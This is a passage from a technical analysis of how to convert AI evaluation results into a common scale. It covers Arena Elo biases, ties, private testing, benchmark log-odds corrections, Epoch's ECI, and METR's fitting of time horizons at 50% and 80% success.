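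Among chatbots, the clearest failure involves models from the same family. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a gap of 105 Elo points. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%, or a gap of 73 points.

They repeated this comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct gap averaged 0.99 times the gap implied by other opponents, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that additivity requires. The average ratio was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes in one generation, and 1.10 for other models from the same company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows the same tendency, though less certainly.

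A likely explanation is that similar models give similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Answers from unrelated models differ in many ways, so taste matters more. Pairs whose answers had more similar wording did get more decisive votes, but different groups of voters could also produce this pattern.

The error is small for most conversions, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Correcting for model family changed ratings by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. But the leaderboard gap between a new version of a model and the previous one will be too small to reflect the full improvement.

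### Draws and ties

Draws compress ratings in the same way as random votes. Matches between the strongest chess engines from the normal starting position mostly end in draws. Suppose an engine wins 8 games out of 100, loses 2 and draws 90. It scores 53%, a lead of only 21 Elo points. Its odds in the decisive games alone are 4 to 1, which would be a lead of 241 points. Even if it won all ten decisive games, it would score 55%, a lead of 35 points.

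Weaker players draw less often than top engines, so the same difference in ability to win produces a larger rating gap among them. Organisers of engine matches often start games from unbalanced openings to get more decisive results, which widens the rating gaps without any change in the engines.

Arena's ties work the same way. In the votes Bakshi and colleagues studied, 35% were ties when the models were unrelated, and 44% were ties when they were versions of the same model. A model that wins 64% of decisive votes leads by 100 points if ties are left out. If 35% of all votes are ties and each counts as half a win, it leads by 64 points.

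Votes from direct chat contain no ties, because Arena discards a comparison when the user skips the choice. As these votes make up more of the total, leaderboard gaps may widen even if the models stay the same. A trend that spans May 2026 could therefore show faster Elo growth partly because the method changed.

How best to treat ties depends on what the ratings will be used for. Counting ties as half-wins suits predicting average scores, while under the Rasch model, leaving them out suits comparing ratings with benchmark answers. Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a model that separately estimates how often a pair ties and how decisive its other votes are, instead of combining both in one number.

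### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Published ratings can be too high even when the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for letting companies test models privately and publish only selected scores. It also finds that companies with proprietary models received much more Arena data than developers of open models, which allowed them to tune their models to Arena. It reports that Arena retired many models without notice, which made the rankings less reliable.

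Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model with 1,000 votes each. By chance alone, the highest score would be about 17 points above their true rating on average. If the company released the top-scoring version and Arena kept its score, the 17 points gained through selection would look like progress.

Arena defends private testing by saying that companies test many versions privately anyway, and that its site lets the public influence which ones they release. As of April 2026, its rules let every company test several versions. They also require Arena to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release, and to list retired models publicly.

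New votes reduce the inflation, because the same version is unlikely to get lucky twice. Adding 4,000 new votes to the original 1,000 would shrink the inflation from 17 points to about 3. The rules do less to limit tuning, because Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models. A model tuned to Arena's voters could gain Elo points without getting better at anything else, and converting its rating would then overstate its time horizon.

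### Which remedies work

Harder prompts widen the compressed rating gaps between strong models, as Arena's Expert category shows. The same difference in ability produces more Elo points on these prompts, so ratings from them need their own conversion constant.

To compare two versions of the same model, direct votes between them work better than any correction to the ratings. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were. Their statistical correction roughly halved the error in the odds between related models on the data they used to develop it, but they couldn't establish that it improves those odds for new releases.

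When the judge is an AI model, an easy improvement is to show it each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues found that this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

It also helps to compare every model with every other one. AlpacaEval compares them all with a single baseline, and when Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. Comparing all pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. A tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength needs fewer comparisons and did almost as well.

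Changing the judge's instructions did little to reduce contradictions. A checklist reduced them slightly, but asking the judge to reason step by step or letting it declare ties increased them. *ELSPR* (2025), which tries to remove contradictory preferences from the data used to train AI judges, also describes the gains from better prompts as limited.

None of this removes an AI judge's preference for its own answers. According to Arena, AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those same answers. The simplest safeguard is to keep models from judging themselves. Detecting differences that neither people nor AI judges notice requires questions with checkable answers, which benchmarks provide.

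## Converting benchmark accuracy to log-odds

Scoring against checkable answers removes the influence of voters' taste, but models still get some answers right by guessing, and even a perfect model would lose marks on faulty questions. An analyst has to correct the raw benchmark score for both effects before taking the logit, then work out how precise the result is.

### Guessing and faulty questions

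The floor is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 25% when every question has four options. The ceiling is the score a perfect model would get, and it falls below 100% when some questions are unanswerable or have the wrong answer in the key. Rescaling the floor to 0 and the ceiling to 1 gives a corrected score of (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). Its log-odds simplify to

log-odds = ln((score − floor)/(ceiling − score))

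The correction can be large for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists error rates for the first version of 43% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on the harder Tier 4, so the ceilings are 57% and 60%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

| Test | Score | Floor | Ceiling | Logit of raw score | Corrected logit |
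|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option test, weaker model | 40% | 25% | 100% | −0.41 | −1.39 |
| Four-option test, stronger model | 70% | 25% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 0% | 57% | −0.49 | 0.69 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0% | 60% | −1.45 | −0.77 |

On the four-option test, the gap between the two models grows from 1.25 to 1.79 logits, because guessing had raised the weaker model's score more. On Tiers 1–3, the correction moves Gemini 3 Pro from below 50% to well above it.

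Subtracting 25% assumes that a model picks at random whenever it can't work out the answer, but a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time. Dividing by 57% assumes that no model gets credit for a faulty problem. If models could get credit for half of the faulty problems, the ceiling would be 78.5% and Gemini 3 Pro's corrected logit would be −0.06 instead of 0.69.

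Repairing the test is therefore better than correcting the score. Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. This version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. When a model has taken both versions, the ECI uses only its score on the second.

Technical failures also lower scores. Epoch AI marked 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers on Tiers 1–3 as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. Leaving those problems out would raise its corrected logit by about 0.1.

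### The standard error of a logit

A score p on n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Near p, the logit changes by 1/(p(1−p)) for each unit of p. Multiplying the two gives

standard error in logits = 1/√(np(1−p))

Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on 290 problems has a standard error of 0.12 logits, or 21 Elo points. Its 19% on the 48 problems of Tier 4 has one of 0.37 logits, or 64 points. These figures are for the uncorrected scores. Correcting for a floor or ceiling stretches the errors along with the scores, so the standard error of the score has to be multiplied by

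(ceiling − floor)/((score − floor)(ceiling − score))

With the ceilings of 57% and 60%, the standard errors rise to 0.23 and 0.44 logits. Neither figure accounts for uncertainty in the ceilings.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. In *DiagnosticIQ*, where many questions come from the same maintenance rule, the true standard error is about six times what the formula gives.

### Why 97% against 99% is a large but uncertain gap

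A model that scores 99% makes a third as many mistakes as one that scores 97%. The gap is 1.12 logits, or 194 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between 50% and 75%. But on a test of 200 questions, the first model makes only four fewer mistakes than the second, two instead of six.

| Scores compared | Gap in logits | Standard error of the gap with 200 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
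|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 50% and 75% | 1.10 | 0.22 | 230 |
| 97% and 99% | 1.12 | 0.82 | 3,400 |

If the better model had made three mistakes instead of two, the gap would have been 0.71 logits, and with one mistake it would have been 1.82. Faulty questions matter just as much when accuracy is this high. If one question in 200 had a wrong answer key, the ceiling would be 99.5% and the corrected gap would be 1.63 logits. With two such questions, the ceiling would be 99% and the better model's corrected logit would be infinite.

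The logit of a perfect score or a zero is finite only if the analyst adds a rule, as with the rating of an unbeaten model. One common rule adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one, which gives 200 out of 200 a logit of 6.0. For the ECI, Epoch AI lowers scores above 99.9% to 99.9% and raises scores below 0.1% to 0.1%, which limits logits to between −6.9 and 6.9, according to its *Methodology*. The logit of a perfect score therefore depends largely on the rule.

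### Why the logit of average accuracy is not ability

Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of solving one question equal ability minus difficulty. The log-odds of the average score on many questions follow this formula only if all the questions are equally hard.

Suppose half the questions on a benchmark have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3. A model with an ability of 0 solves 95% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones, so it scores 50%. A model with an ability of 1 solves 98% and 12%, so it scores 55%, which has a logit of 0.2. The models differ by 1 logit in ability, but the logits of their scores differ by only 0.2, because the weaker model already solves nearly all the easy questions and both models fail most of the hard ones.

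Real benchmarks usually have questions at many levels in between. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then approximately

log-odds of average accuracy = (ability − average difficulty)/√(1 + 0.35s²)

The 0.35 comes from replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve of standard deviation 1.7, which fits it closely. Averaging over the questions adds their variance, s², to the normal curve's variance of 1.7². Dividing the sum by 1.7² gives 1 + 0.35s².

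| Spread of difficulties (s) | Logits shown per logit of ability | What two logits of ability show up as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

The shrinkage weakens slightly as ability rises above the average difficulty. For s = 2, exact averaging turns the first two logits above the average into 1.24, the next two into 1.39 and the two after that into 1.62. A single slope is therefore a good approximation in the middle of a benchmark's range but a worse one near the top.

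The same gain in ability can therefore look half as large on a benchmark whose questions vary in difficulty as on one whose questions are equally hard. An analyst who has every model's result on every question can estimate the difficulties and correct for this. For most benchmarks, only averages are available, so the analyst has to infer each benchmark's slope by comparing it with other benchmarks that the same models took.

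### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their model is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. The slope reflects how widely the difficulties of the questions vary, so a varied benchmark has a low α.

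The data consist of 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Overlap between benchmarks makes up for the missing scores. For example, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. In an earlier dataset from Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. OTIS Mock AIME therefore helps place GSM8K and FrontierMath on one scale, although hardly any model gets an informative score on both. To keep the overlap high, Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores.

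They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which finds the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values (regularization) keeps the estimates from growing without limit. The differences are measured in accuracy rather than logits, so predicting 97% for a model that scored 99% counts the same as predicting 50% for one that scored 52%. In squared logits, the first error would count about 200 times as much as the second, and the noisiest scores, near the ends of the scale, would dominate the fit.

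As with Elo ratings, the zero point is arbitrary. So is the unit, because doubling every C and D while halving every α changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit of capability therefore adds one logit on WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Using other benchmarks as the anchor made little difference to the estimates. Dropping random sets of benchmarks gave growth rates of 0.43 to 0.64 units a year in 95% of trials.

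The fit gives less support to the logistic curve itself. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores just as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). Going from 97% to 99% takes the same increase in ability as going from 50% to 52% on the straight line, but 14 times as much on the logistic curve. The choice of curve therefore largely determines how much ability a gain near the top represents, and these data don't show which curve is right.

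A single capability number also leaves a lot of variation unexplained. The typical error in those tests was about 10 percentage points, partly because models have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, as did Gemini models on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models still scored near zero.

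Another drawback of working with averages is that splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would double its influence, even though the answers would be the same.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI uses the same equation with more data and a different fitting method. It now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models released since 2023. Epoch AI first rescales scores to correct for guessing and known errors, then takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort. A model needs at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90% to be included, but its scores outside that range then count too.

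Epoch AI has replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, σ_b, which is the standard deviation of scores around the curve at the 50% mark. The expected noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, in the same proportion as sampling error does:

standard deviation = 2σ_b√(p(1−p))

A benchmark with a σ_b of 0.1, the central value in Epoch AI's starting assumptions, is as noisy as a test of 25 independent questions, even if it has thousands of questions. Much of the scatter comes from models being better at some subjects than at others. The standard error of a logit describes how precisely a score measures performance on that benchmark, but the same score can be a far less precise measure of general ability.

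The last step rescales and shifts the capabilities so that the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, take their fixed values. It divides every slope by the same factor that multiplies the capabilities, so the predicted scores stay the same. The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so one Rosetta Stone unit equals about 24 ECI points. Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.69 units a year since spring 2024, which converts to 16 ECI points a year. This is close to the 14 that Epoch AI reports since September 2024, although the two fits use different data and methods.

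The number of logits in an ECI point depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Logits per ECI point | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
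| Logits gained in a year at 14 ECI points | 1.1 | 2.9 |

To convert one score into an ECI estimate, the analyst solves the equation for capability:

ECI = difficulty + logit of corrected score/slope

An error of half a logit therefore becomes about 6 ECI points on WeirdML but only 2.4 on ARC-AGI.

*A benchmark is a sensor* uses this approach to put error bars on the ECI implied by hypothetical scores. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The ±0.75 looks too small, since sampling error on 48 problems would alone contribute about ±1.4 ECI points. The growth in the error bar is probably exaggerated, because the calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, which makes the error at 95% five times the error at 50%. If the noise shrank near 0% and 100%, as it does in the current ECI, the error at 95% would be 2.3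 times the error at 50%.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes giving each model four abilities instead of one, with each benchmark drawing on them in different proportions. It also builds the guessing floor into the curve instead of subtracting it from the scores. Subtracting the floor fails when a model scores 23% on a four-option test, because the corrected score is negative and has no logit. With the floor in the curve, 23% can be treated as a result slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

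### When one benchmark is enough

Logits from a single benchmark are enough to compare models that took the same test under the same conditions, as long as their corrected scores lie roughly between 10% and 90%. If one model scores 30% and another 60%, the gap is 1.25 logits on that test. The analyst can also use one benchmark to check whether progress has sped up, because the benchmark's slope cancels out.

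A joint fit is necessary when the models took different tests, when they span a wider range than any one test covers, or when the analyst wants to measure general ability rather than skill at one kind of question. Ho and colleagues tested how well joint capability scores and single-benchmark logits each predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Joint scores explained 85% of the variation, and logits from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average horizon, even though that benchmark, like most of METR's tasks, tests software work. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models. All of these figures probably make the method look better than it is, because any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

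Estimates from a joint fit change as Epoch AI adds data. OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, had an ECI of 144.3 in the earlier dataset. Epoch AI later put o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, which excludes the earlier estimate. The difference equals more than two months of progress at 14 points a year. Anyone calculating a growth rate should therefore take all the ECI values from the same release.

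## Fitting a time horizon and moving between 50% and 80% success

METR uses the logarithm of a task's human time as its difficulty, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores. METR therefore has only two numbers to estimate for each model, the time horizon h and the horizon slope β. Success falls by β logits when the natural logarithm of human time rises by one. Together, h and β give the horizon at 80% success or any other rate.

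### From runs to a curve

Most of METR's 2026 figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks: 66 single-step software questions that take people seconds, 157 longer tasks from HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on this suite, and most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. The update adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

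Each task needs a human time, for which METR takes the geometric mean of people's successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average two hours rather than two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale and because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, report in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing and that METR uses a time supplied by an expert for these.

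Each model then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Every run counts as a success or a failure, so if a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The curve that METR fits to these results is

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

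where σ is the logistic curve and t is the task's human time. The log-odds of success are therefore β(ln h − ln t), which is zero when t equals h. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.1 on half-hour tasks, a 75% chance, and −1.1 on eight-hour tasks, a 25% chance.

METR chooses the h and β that make the model's results most likely, which means maximising the sum, over all tasks, of

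weight × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p))

Here S is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, and p is the probability on the curve. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family as 16 tasks and counting it as one.

Running a model on a new task usually adds more information than running it again on an old one, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian find that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task are all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. METR allows for this in its margins of error by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of runs, and refitting the curve to each sample. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000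 times.

### How the fit differs from item response theory

Item response theory estimates abilities and difficulties together from right and wrong answers. Its standard two-parameter model has the same form as the Rosetta Stone model, but with a difficulty and a slope for each task instead of each benchmark. METR replaces the difficulty with ln t and the ability with ln h, and attaches the slope to the AI model instead of the task, which leaves far fewer unknowns. With 228 tasks and the 26 AI models that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the counts of unknowns before anyone fixes a zero point or unit are as follows.

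| Statistical model | Estimated for each task | Estimated for each AI model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | difficulty, discrimination | ability | 482 |
| Rasch | difficulty | ability | 254 |
| METR's fit | nothing | horizon, slope | 52 |
| METR's fit with one shared slope | nothing | horizon | 27, including the slope |

One advantage is that METR can compute each model's horizon separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old results, unlike in a joint fit such as the ECI. Another is that the result is in hours, so there is no abstract ability score to translate.

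However, the curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. If every model fails a one-hour task, item response theory gives it a high difficulty, whereas METR's fit can only attribute the failures to chance. The fit also ignores guessing, although some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions, which a random guess gets right 25% of the time. Kwa and colleagues report that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

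### From 50% to any other success rate

The human time at which a model succeeds with probability p follows from setting the log-odds on the curve equal to the log-odds of p:

β(ln h − ln t) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Solving for t gives

p% horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, 1/p − 1 = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β). The 20% horizon is longer by the same factor. The table shows how many times shorter the horizon becomes at higher success rates.

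| Success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.86 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 13 | 39 |
| 95% | 19 | 31 | 135 |
| 99% | 99 | 209 | 2,100 |

For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be 7 minutes if the slope β is 1 and 20 seconds if β is 0.6. A small error in the slope therefore makes 99% horizon estimates useless, and METR doesn't report them. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

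Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and 0.77. The slope is β = 1.39/ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon). The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

METR published an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is 5.5 times as long, so β is 0.81. The gap was much wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 70 minutes, a ratio of 10 and a β of 0.6.

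The wide gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons may come more from the fit than from the model. The next measurements don't support the idea that newer models have become less reliable relative to their 50% horizons. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's later Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon were 16 hours, the longest that METR could measure reliably at the time, the ratio would be back to 5.2.

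### How an error in the slope moves both horizons

In March 2026, METR published a note on these problems by Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR. The note explains a mistake METR had just corrected. Until 3 March, the fit included a penalty proportional to β² (regularization), which pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

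A flatter curve can lengthen one model's horizon and shorten another's, because it pivots around the tasks where the data are. Suppose the data establish that a strong model completes 73% of two-hour tasks and a weak model completes 27%. Reducing β from 1 to 0.8 without changing those success rates has these effects:

| | 50% horizon, β = 1 | 50% horizon, β = 0.8 | 80% horizon, β = 1 | 80% horizon, β = 0.8 |
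|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 5.4 hours | 7.0 hours | 82 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Weak model | 44 minutes | 34 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |

Barry reports the same pattern in METR's results. The penalty had raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered weak models', which exaggerated the growth from weak to strong models. It had also generally lowered 80% horizons.

Removing the penalty didn't eliminate every cause of shallow slopes. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and refitted the curve. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

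The reason is that the logistic curve rises very close to 100% on easy tasks, where a failure counts heavily against the fit. A failure lowers the sum that METR maximises by 0.69 where the curve predicts 50% success and by 6.9 where it predicts 99.9%. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. For a strong model, the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When Barry removed the failures, the slope could rise from 0.6 to above 0.9, and the curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

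Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop, because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Few tasks were long enough to constrain the right-hand side of its curve. When that happens, a model's failures on tasks of a few minutes partly determine its horizon of many hours.

### Which curve predicts unseen tasks best

Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One gives all AI models the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995, which allows for one failure in 200 on even the easiest tasks. Others use curves that approach 100% more slowly, or minimise squared errors so that a surprising failure affects the fit less. The rest smooth the success rates directly, without using a formula for the curve.

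For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and as much as doubled their 80% horizons, the same directions of change as in the short-task experiment. This suggests that METR's curves for recent models are still too shallow.

Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting each curve and predicting the model's success on the missing family. The shared slope predicted best on both measures of error. He had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, and an infinitely strong pull would give every model the same slope.

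Nguyen and Fithian confirm the result with 26 models. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With the tasks available, fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information, though the models' true slopes may still differ. The best shape for the curve is less certain, because several other curves, including METR's own, predicted nearly as well in Barry's test.

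With the shared slope, Barry's figures imply that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. The ratio is 5.2 and β is 0.84, close to GPT-5's. The shared slope also makes the result less sensitive to errors in human times. Barry's rough correction for these errors lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% with its own slope but by only 6% with the shared one.

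### Why a shared slope makes the log horizon an ability

When β is the same for every AI model, METR's equation can be written as

log-odds of success = β ln h − β ln t

The first term depends only on the model and the second only on the task, so this is the Rasch model, with β ln h as the ability and β ln t as the difficulty. The gap between two models is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their horizons, whatever the length of the task.

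This rule fails when each model has its own slope. Suppose model A has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, and model B a horizon of three hours and a β of 1.

| Human time | A's success | B's success | A's lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% | 86% | −0.5 |
| 2 hours | 60% | 60% | 0.0 |
| 16 hours | 30% | 16% | 0.8 |

Model A has the longer 50% horizon, but model B has the longer 80% horizon (45 minutes, compared with 24 for A). So there is no single answer to which model is more able, or to how many Elo points separate them. When all models share a slope, their curves never cross, both horizons rank them in the same order, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model.

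Because models now share a slope, a new model's results affect that slope, and adding the model can slightly change the horizons of older models. METR's earlier method avoided this, which was one of its advantages over item response theory.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether METR's horizons behave like abilities. They fitted a Rasch-type model in which each task has its own difficulty and average difficulty need not rise in a straight line with log human time. After rescaling, the abilities from this model were almost identical to the logarithms of the shared-slope horizons, and matched them more closely than the new model's own horizons did. The logarithm of a shared-slope horizon may therefore be a good measure of ability even where the horizon in hours is somewhat wrong. Nguyen and Fithian caution that the match would have failed if difficulty had departed further from a straight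 line.

### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so there are two ways to define an 80% horizon. Moss (2026) separates them in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

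The marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task of average difficulty, but half of the half-hour tasks are 3 logits easier than that and half are 3 logits harder. It completes 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because success can't go above 100%. At 50% success, the gains and losses cancel (95% and 5% average 50%), so the typical and marginal 50% horizons are the same. This is the same shrinkage that mixed difficulties cause in benchmark scores, but among tasks of one length.

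Moss reanalysed METR's data with a Bayesian version of item response theory, which estimates how widely difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's reported 80% horizons were close to the typical horizon and overstated what models can do at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten.

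Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, disagreed in the comments on Moss's post. He pointed out that METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length. It fits its curve to every run on every task, so the easy and hard tasks around one hour all affect the curve there. That makes its 80% horizon closer to the marginal one. Kwa expects it to be too short if anything, because errors in human times flatten the curve further. Barry agreed. Moss conceded that he was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was properly marginal either, since METR doesn't explicitly average over difficulties.

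Kwa and Barry make the stronger argument. Nguyen and Fithian use the marginal definition, in which the horizon is the human time at which a model's average success over tasks of that length equals the stated rate. METR's curve estimates this average directly, but the estimate is accurate only where the average follows a logistic curve. Barry's short-task experiment gives reason to doubt that it does at 80%.

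The size of the marginal horizon is still unsettled. Barry built a Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Moss's model gave one leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Barry guesses that the difference arose because Moss measured the spread of difficulty on all tasks, including those with only an estimated human time. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty, and a larger spread makes the marginal horizon shorter. Moss agreed that this was plausible and thought that any current 80% horizon depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

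The choice of definition has little effect on growth rates, but it shifts forecast dates. In Moss's model, horizons double every 4.3 months. A typical 80% horizon is about 26 times longer than the marginal one, a gap of 4.7 doublings, or 20 months. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss forecasts a one-month horizon in February 2029 under the typical definition and 20 months later, in October 2030, under the marginal one.

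### Which horizon to convert

The 50% horizon from a fit with a shared slope is the best choice for conversion. It avoids the dispute between typical and marginal horizons, and its logarithm is an ability in the Rasch model. All the horizons should come from the same version of the task suite.

If only METR's published horizons are available, the 50% figure is still preferable for models whose horizons are well inside the range of task lengths. For a model near the top of that range, it helps to recover the slope β from the two horizons first. A slope far from other models' slopes, like the 0.6 for Opus 4.6, suggests that the 50% horizon may be too long. Averaging the 50% and 80% figures wouldn't solve this, because both are points on the same doubtful curve.

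An 80% horizon is not a substitute for a 50% horizon, because using it as one understates a model's ability by 1.39 logits, or 241 Elo points. This is the difference in log-odds between 80% and 50% success, so it is the same whatever the slope. 80% horizons can still give a growth rate if every model has one and all the models share the same slope.

Uncertainty in a horizon is easiest to state as a factor. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The true horizon could therefore be 2.3 times shorter than the estimate or 5.5 times longer. Writing this as "12 hours plus or minus 30" would make the lower end negative. At a β of 0.84, the whole interval covers 2.1 logits, or about 370 Elo points.

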